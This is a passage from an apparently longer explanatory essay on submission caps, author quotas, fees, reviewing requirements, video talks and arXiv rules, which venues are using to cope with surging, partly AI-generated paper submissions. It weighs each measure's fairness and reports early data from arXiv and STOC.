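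A conference can also reject more papers than its cap requires. Suppose two professors are each on 21 papers, one of which they wrote together. If the organisers reject each professor's latest submission, they lose two papers, but rejecting only the joint paper would bring both professors within the limit. *Accept More, Reject Less* (2025) treats this as an optimisation problem. Let xᵢ be 1 if paper i stays and 0 if the conference rejects it. The task is to

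maximise x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, with no more than b papers staying for any author

where b is the cap. On 11 years of ICLR submissions, this method kept up to 19.23% more papers. That is the best case, and the limits were hypothetical because ICLR had no cap in those years.

Rejecting the fewest papers can be unfair. A joint paper rejected to save two others may be a student's only submission, while the two saved may belong to people with ten more. A simpler remedy is to count each author's submissions at the deadline and give anyone over the limit two days to choose what to withdraw. Shah cites evidence that authors are fairly good at judging which of their own papers are best, although co-authors don't always agree.

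### A quota that depends on the number of authors

Shah proposes that a paper with many authors should use up less of each person's allowance than a solo paper, but it is hard to decide how much less. If a paper with n authors counted as 1/n of a submission for each of them, somebody with an allowance of two could submit two papers alone, or 18 by adding eight coauthors who did no work to each.

To find a safer cost, Shah uses a model of how people divide credit, which surveys of researchers support. The lead author of a paper with a authors gets a share of 1/Hₐ, where

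Hₐ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/a

For two authors this sum is 1.5, so the lead author gets two-thirds of the credit. For nine it is 2.83, so the lead author gets 35%.

Let k be each person's allowance and f(a) the cost to each author of a paper with a authors. Somebody who works alone can submit k / f(1) papers and gets full credit for each. If they add a − 1 idle names and remain lead author, they can submit k / f(a) papers but get only 1/Hₐ of the credit for each. Padding doesn't pay if

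k / f(1) ≥ (k / f(a)) × (1 / Hₐ)

This rearranges to f(a) ≥ f(1) / Hₐ. A higher cost would penalise real teams for no benefit, so Shah takes the lowest cost that meets the condition. If a solo paper costs 1, that is

f(a) = 1 / Hₐ

Shah calls this the *harmonic quota* because the sums Hₐ are harmonic numbers. The result also nearly holds for non-lead authors, who can gain at most one extra paper's worth of credit by padding.

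Under this formula, a long enough author list would allow any number of papers. Shah therefore adds a fixed charge per paper, on the grounds that everyone named on it benefits and adds to the queue. Organisers choose N₁, the number of papers allowed to somebody who always works alone, and N∞, a ceiling that nobody can exceed however many co-authors they have. Each person gets an allowance of N₁, and the cost becomes

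f(a) = N₁/N∞ + (1 − N₁/N∞) / Hₐ

With N₁ = 2 and N∞ = 20, a five-author paper counts as 0.1 + 0.9 / 2.283 = 0.49 of a paper towards each author's limit, so a person could submit four such papers.

TMLR uses a more generous version, which allows two solo papers a year or nine papers with nine authors each, and doubles both limits for its reviewers and editors. Shah is one of the journal's editors-in-chief (TMLR announced the appointment in January 2025), so TMLR's adoption of the rule is not an independent endorsement.

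The basic formula cannot produce TMLR's numbers, because an allowance of 2 would pay for only 2 × 2.83 = 5.7 nine-author papers. Shah's general rule raises each number in the sum to a power p, chosen so that

1 + 1/2ᵖ + 1/3ᵖ + … + 1/9ᵖ = 9/2

The solution is p ≈ 0.54, and a nine-author paper counts as 2/9, or 0.222, towards each author's allowance. Somebody who submits one solo paper and four nine-author papers uses 1 + 4 × 0.222 = 1.89, which is 94% of the allowance. A fifth nine-author paper would bring the total to 2.11, which TMLR would not allow.

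| Authors on every paper | Plain cap of two | Harmonic quota, no fixed charge | TMLR | Cost of 1/a each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 9 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 18 |

### Does the quota invite padded author lists?

TMLR's version rewards padding the author list. Shah acknowledges that the protection fails when p is less than 1. A lead author who adds eight idle names to every paper can submit nine papers instead of two. Each paper earns the lead author 1/2.83 of the credit, so their total rises from 2 to 3.18, a gain of 59%.

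The real incentive to add names is probably stronger, because Shah's model assumes that people who read CVs divide the credit for a paper among its authors. If they instead count each paper in full, nine padded papers count as nine, and even the basic harmonic quota would let an author go from two papers to five by padding. Only a plain cap, or something stricter, would then give no reward for adding names.

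However, the added people use up their own allowances. Nine people who list one another on every paper can submit nine papers together, half of the 18 they could have submitted separately. Padding author lists adds to TMLR's work only if the extra names belong to people who wouldn't otherwise have used their allowances. A papermill could find such people among its customers. TMLR requires every author to have an OpenReview profile and to have made a substantial intellectual contribution, but it can't easily check the contribution. It can also impose lifetime bans on people who open duplicate accounts, and desk-rejected papers count towards the allowance.

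An organiser worried about padding could allow five nine-author papers instead of nine. This brings p back to 1 and restores the protection in Shah's model, but people who really work in large teams could then submit fewer papers.

### Making authors pay in money or reviews

IJCAI, another large AI conference, charged $100 per submission in 2026, but waived the fee if none of a paper's authors appeared on another submission. A fee costs more per accepted paper when the papers are weak. An author whose papers each have a 60% chance of acceptance would pay an average of $167 per accepted paper, compared with $2,000 if the chance were 5%. That $2,000 is about a quarter of what a mill might earn by selling six places on an IEEE paper at the prices given earlier.

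The waiver sensibly spares people with a single paper, but it doesn't always help the right people. A mill whose customers each appear on one paper would pay nothing, while a student would have to pay if their supervisor was also on someone else's paper. A company would hardly notice $100, but it could be a lot for a student in a poor country who has no grant.

Requiring authors to review other submissions takes their time rather than their money. If a paper needs four reviews of three hours each, its authors could make up for that work with 12 hours of reviewing. That is little compared with a year's research, but it would more than double the effort for somebody who spends one working day on each machine-made paper. That person could also have an AI system write the reviews, so the requirement only helps if area chairs check them.

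This system can quickly come under strain, as it did at ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for several language technology conferences. *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (ACL Rolling Review, 2026) reports 17,087 submissions in May, 62% more than in January. The number of reviewers rose by only 23%, and qualified area chairs went from 1,415 to 1,424. The organisers lowered the standard for reviewers and gave more work to authors with several papers, including some who had asked for a light load. They apologised for the late notice, and let authors who objected withdraw their papers without the usual penalty.

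They also conceded that reviews might suffer, and said most of the excess was good-faith research. The committees of their parent association are now considering limits on submissions for the first time. Required reviewing had supplied some of the extra labour but had not kept submissions down to a level the system could handle.

Penalties for bad reviewing can hurt co-authors much as caps do. ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* describes how CVPR 2025 required every qualified author to review, and rejected 19 otherwise acceptable papers because one of their authors had written a "highly irresponsible" review. CVPR's policy is at least easy to understand, whereas ACL Rolling Review's earlier rules were so complicated that people in big laboratories struggled to coordinate who should review.

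### Putting names on rejected papers

Double-blind review protects the reputation of people who submit many bad papers, like the quick author in the earlier calculation. ICLR removes some of that protection by publishing rejected papers with their authors' names after review ends. TMLR also leaves rejected papers public, but lets their authors stay anonymous.

Publishing rejected papers with their authors' names deters people who expect colleagues or employers to look them up. It does little to deter someone who needs only one acceptance for a visa application, since the official reading the application is unlikely to search for rejections. It can also embarrass a student whose first paper had an honest mistake. ICLR has had this policy from the beginning, and its submissions have still grown enormously, so naming authors is clearly not enough by itself. The policy might have more effect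 if hiring committees looked at rejected papers, but they would need to remember how often good papers are rejected.

STOC goes further by naming authors from the start and posting every submission publicly. Its committee argues that authors should stand behind their work, and that reviewers can use AI on a public paper without breaking confidentiality. STOC allows both authors and reviewers to use AI if they disclose it. The drawback of naming authors is losing double-blind review, which protects unknown authors from reviewers' bias towards famous names.

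### Asking authors to explain the paper on video

STOC also requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties. The committee worries that people can now use AI to solve an important open problem without understanding it, and would then be unable to answer questions at the conference. The presenter must be a real author and visible on screen. STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper just because the talk is poor.

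A video is a better test of authorship than a form that everyone signs. If a company sells all the places on a paper, one of the buyers still has to explain it on video. But that person could read out an AI-written script, and only one author has to appear, so the video isn't evidence that the others contributed. Answers to live questions would be harder to fake, though live sessions would take more work to arrange. Watching all the videos would take about 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members, but reviewers don't have to watch them.

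Nervous speakers and people who find English difficult are the most likely to be penalised by mistake. STOC tells reviewers to ignore production quality and invites authors to email the chair if they need an exception to any of the new rules. An organiser who copies the idea should probably drop the permission to reject a paper for its talk alone. A bad talk is a good reason to question the authors, but a correct and important proof is worth publishing even if its author is a poor speaker.

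### arXiv's other barriers

ArXiv had already tightened its rules three times in the year before the cap. In late 2025 it stopped accepting computer science surveys and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. The Decoder reports that arXiv had never officially accepted such papers, and that moderators had let them in at their discretion. The rule is well suited to blocking the redundant surveys described earlier, but it delays good surveys by months in a field where they may soon be out of date. Authors can try to get around the rule by presenting a survey as ordinary research.

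In January 2026 arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author. Previously, an academic email address had been enough. The change stops people from opening endless new accounts, but an endorsement shows only that somebody was willing to vouch for the author, and mills may be able to buy one. The requirement is hardest on people outside universities and on those in places where few colleagues use arXiv.

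In May, arXiv announced one-year bans for people who submit unchecked AI output. Unlike a rejection, a ban stops someone from submitting repeatedly until a paper gets through. But a critic cited in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) said the policy would be hard to apply at scale. That seems right, since most invented references were getting past arXiv's moderators. Some authors copy such references in good faith, so arXiv should hear their explanations before banning anyone.

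Submissions reached a record in September despite the survey and endorsement rules. The rules may still have kept out many bad papers, but the submission total doesn't show how many.

### Venues that work differently

Raffel suggests changing the venue instead of limiting authors. The least serious of his three ideas is a journal that accepts only handwritten papers, plots included. An author could copy out a machine-made paper by hand, but the tedium would discourage most people from doing it often. The rule would also exclude people who can't write by hand. The previous section discussed the second idea, a fully automatic journal.

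The most practical idea is a conference without submissions. A committee would invite researchers whose work from the past year or so had proved important to talk about any of their current work. Nobody could gain an invitation by sending in more papers, and the committee could judge from a year's evidence instead of a few hours' reading. But committee members can nominate only people they have heard of, so researchers at famous laboratories would have an even greater advantage than they do now. Such a conference could work well alongside a venue that accepts submissions from anybody, but it would be a poor replacement for one.

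### Early results

ArXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October, the first month of its cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, but submissions had doubled in two years, growing by nearly 3% a month, so the increase is weak evidence that the cap failed.

The total could easily hide a useful effect. If 500 people had each been submitting six papers a month and the cap held them all to two, it would remove 2,000 papers, or 5% of September's total, and two months of ordinary growth would replace them. Conference deadlines also affect the total. Researchers had to submit 1,665 STOC papers to arXiv by 2 November, and the total rose by 1,789 from September to October. Many of them would probably have done so around then anyway, but STOC's rule may explain part of the increase.

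The total is also a poor measure of what arXiv wants to achieve, and even a fall in October would not have proved that the cap worked. More useful measures would be how many papers now come from people who used to submit three or more a month, how many of those people have switched to a co-author's account, and how long everyone else waits.

The public list from STOC has 1,665 papers, about twice the 800 or so in each of the previous two years. The committee had thought 1,200 to 1,600 likely, and perhaps many more without new rules. Two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, had recently grown by 50% and 66%. This suggests that STOC's rules deterred few people, but the evidence is weak because its deadline was later and AI tools were improving in the meantime. Without the rules there might have been 2,500 papers. A cap of five papers per person could not have cut the total by much, since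 it affects only people who would have submitted six or more.

STOC also changed several rules at once, so it will be hard to tell which ones had any effect. An organiser who wants to know whether a rule works should introduce one rule at a time or, better, in only part of the venue. ArXiv could have started its cap in a randomly chosen half of its subject categories and compared them with the rest. JPART, a public administration journal, has at least made its cap a one-year pilot, with a review in June 2027. It limits desk-rejected papers separately from total submissions, so people whose papers deserve a full review can submit more. Organisers could also ask authors first, as Rabani, Canetti and Servedio are doing in *FOCS community survey* before they change the rules of another leading theory conference.

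### Newcomers, poorer institutions and other venues

The objection about newcomers is strongest where rules depend on whom a researcher knows. A self-taught researcher with two excellent papers can submit only one to ICLR without finding a qualified co-author, and needs an endorsement before posting either on arXiv. The ICLR chairs reply that their limit helps first-time authors too, because every paper gets a fairer review when fewer are submitted. This is plausible for most newcomers, who have only one good paper. For those with more, a conference could lift the limit once one paper passes review, or let an area chair grant exceptions.

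Poorer institutions also complain that limits favour large teams. Under arXiv's cap, a large laboratory has many people who can submit, while a researcher with no colleagues can submit only two papers a month. Under TMLR's quota, somebody in a big team can appear on nine papers, while a theorist who works alone gets two, or four by agreeing to review. Fees add to the disadvantage. But having no limits favours whoever can afford the most AI-generated papers. A rich group could send all 166 papers from the FARS run described earlier to a conference without a cap, but only 20 to ICLR under one person's name. Small caps on everybody, with generous exceptions and no fees for people who can't pay, are probably fairer to poorer researchers than no caps at all.

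The hardest objection to answer is that limits can send papers elsewhere without reducing the total work for reviewers. An author with 30 papers can submit 20 to ICLR and the other ten to the next conference. Some organisers want authors to go elsewhere. SocArXiv, a preprint archive for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI for roughly three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), says the pause was meant to relieve moderators, give them time to write a policy and encourage these authors to find other outlets.

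A conference can reasonably put its own reviewers first when it sets a cap, and a paper that the cap keeps out of ICLR may never be accepted at another selective venue. But if every conference sets its own cap of 20, an author can still submit 60 papers a year across three conferences. Several of the largest conferences already use OpenReview, so they could give each author a single yearly allowance to divide among them. Authors would then have a reason to save it for their best work, though a mistake in the shared record could shut someone out of several conferences at once.
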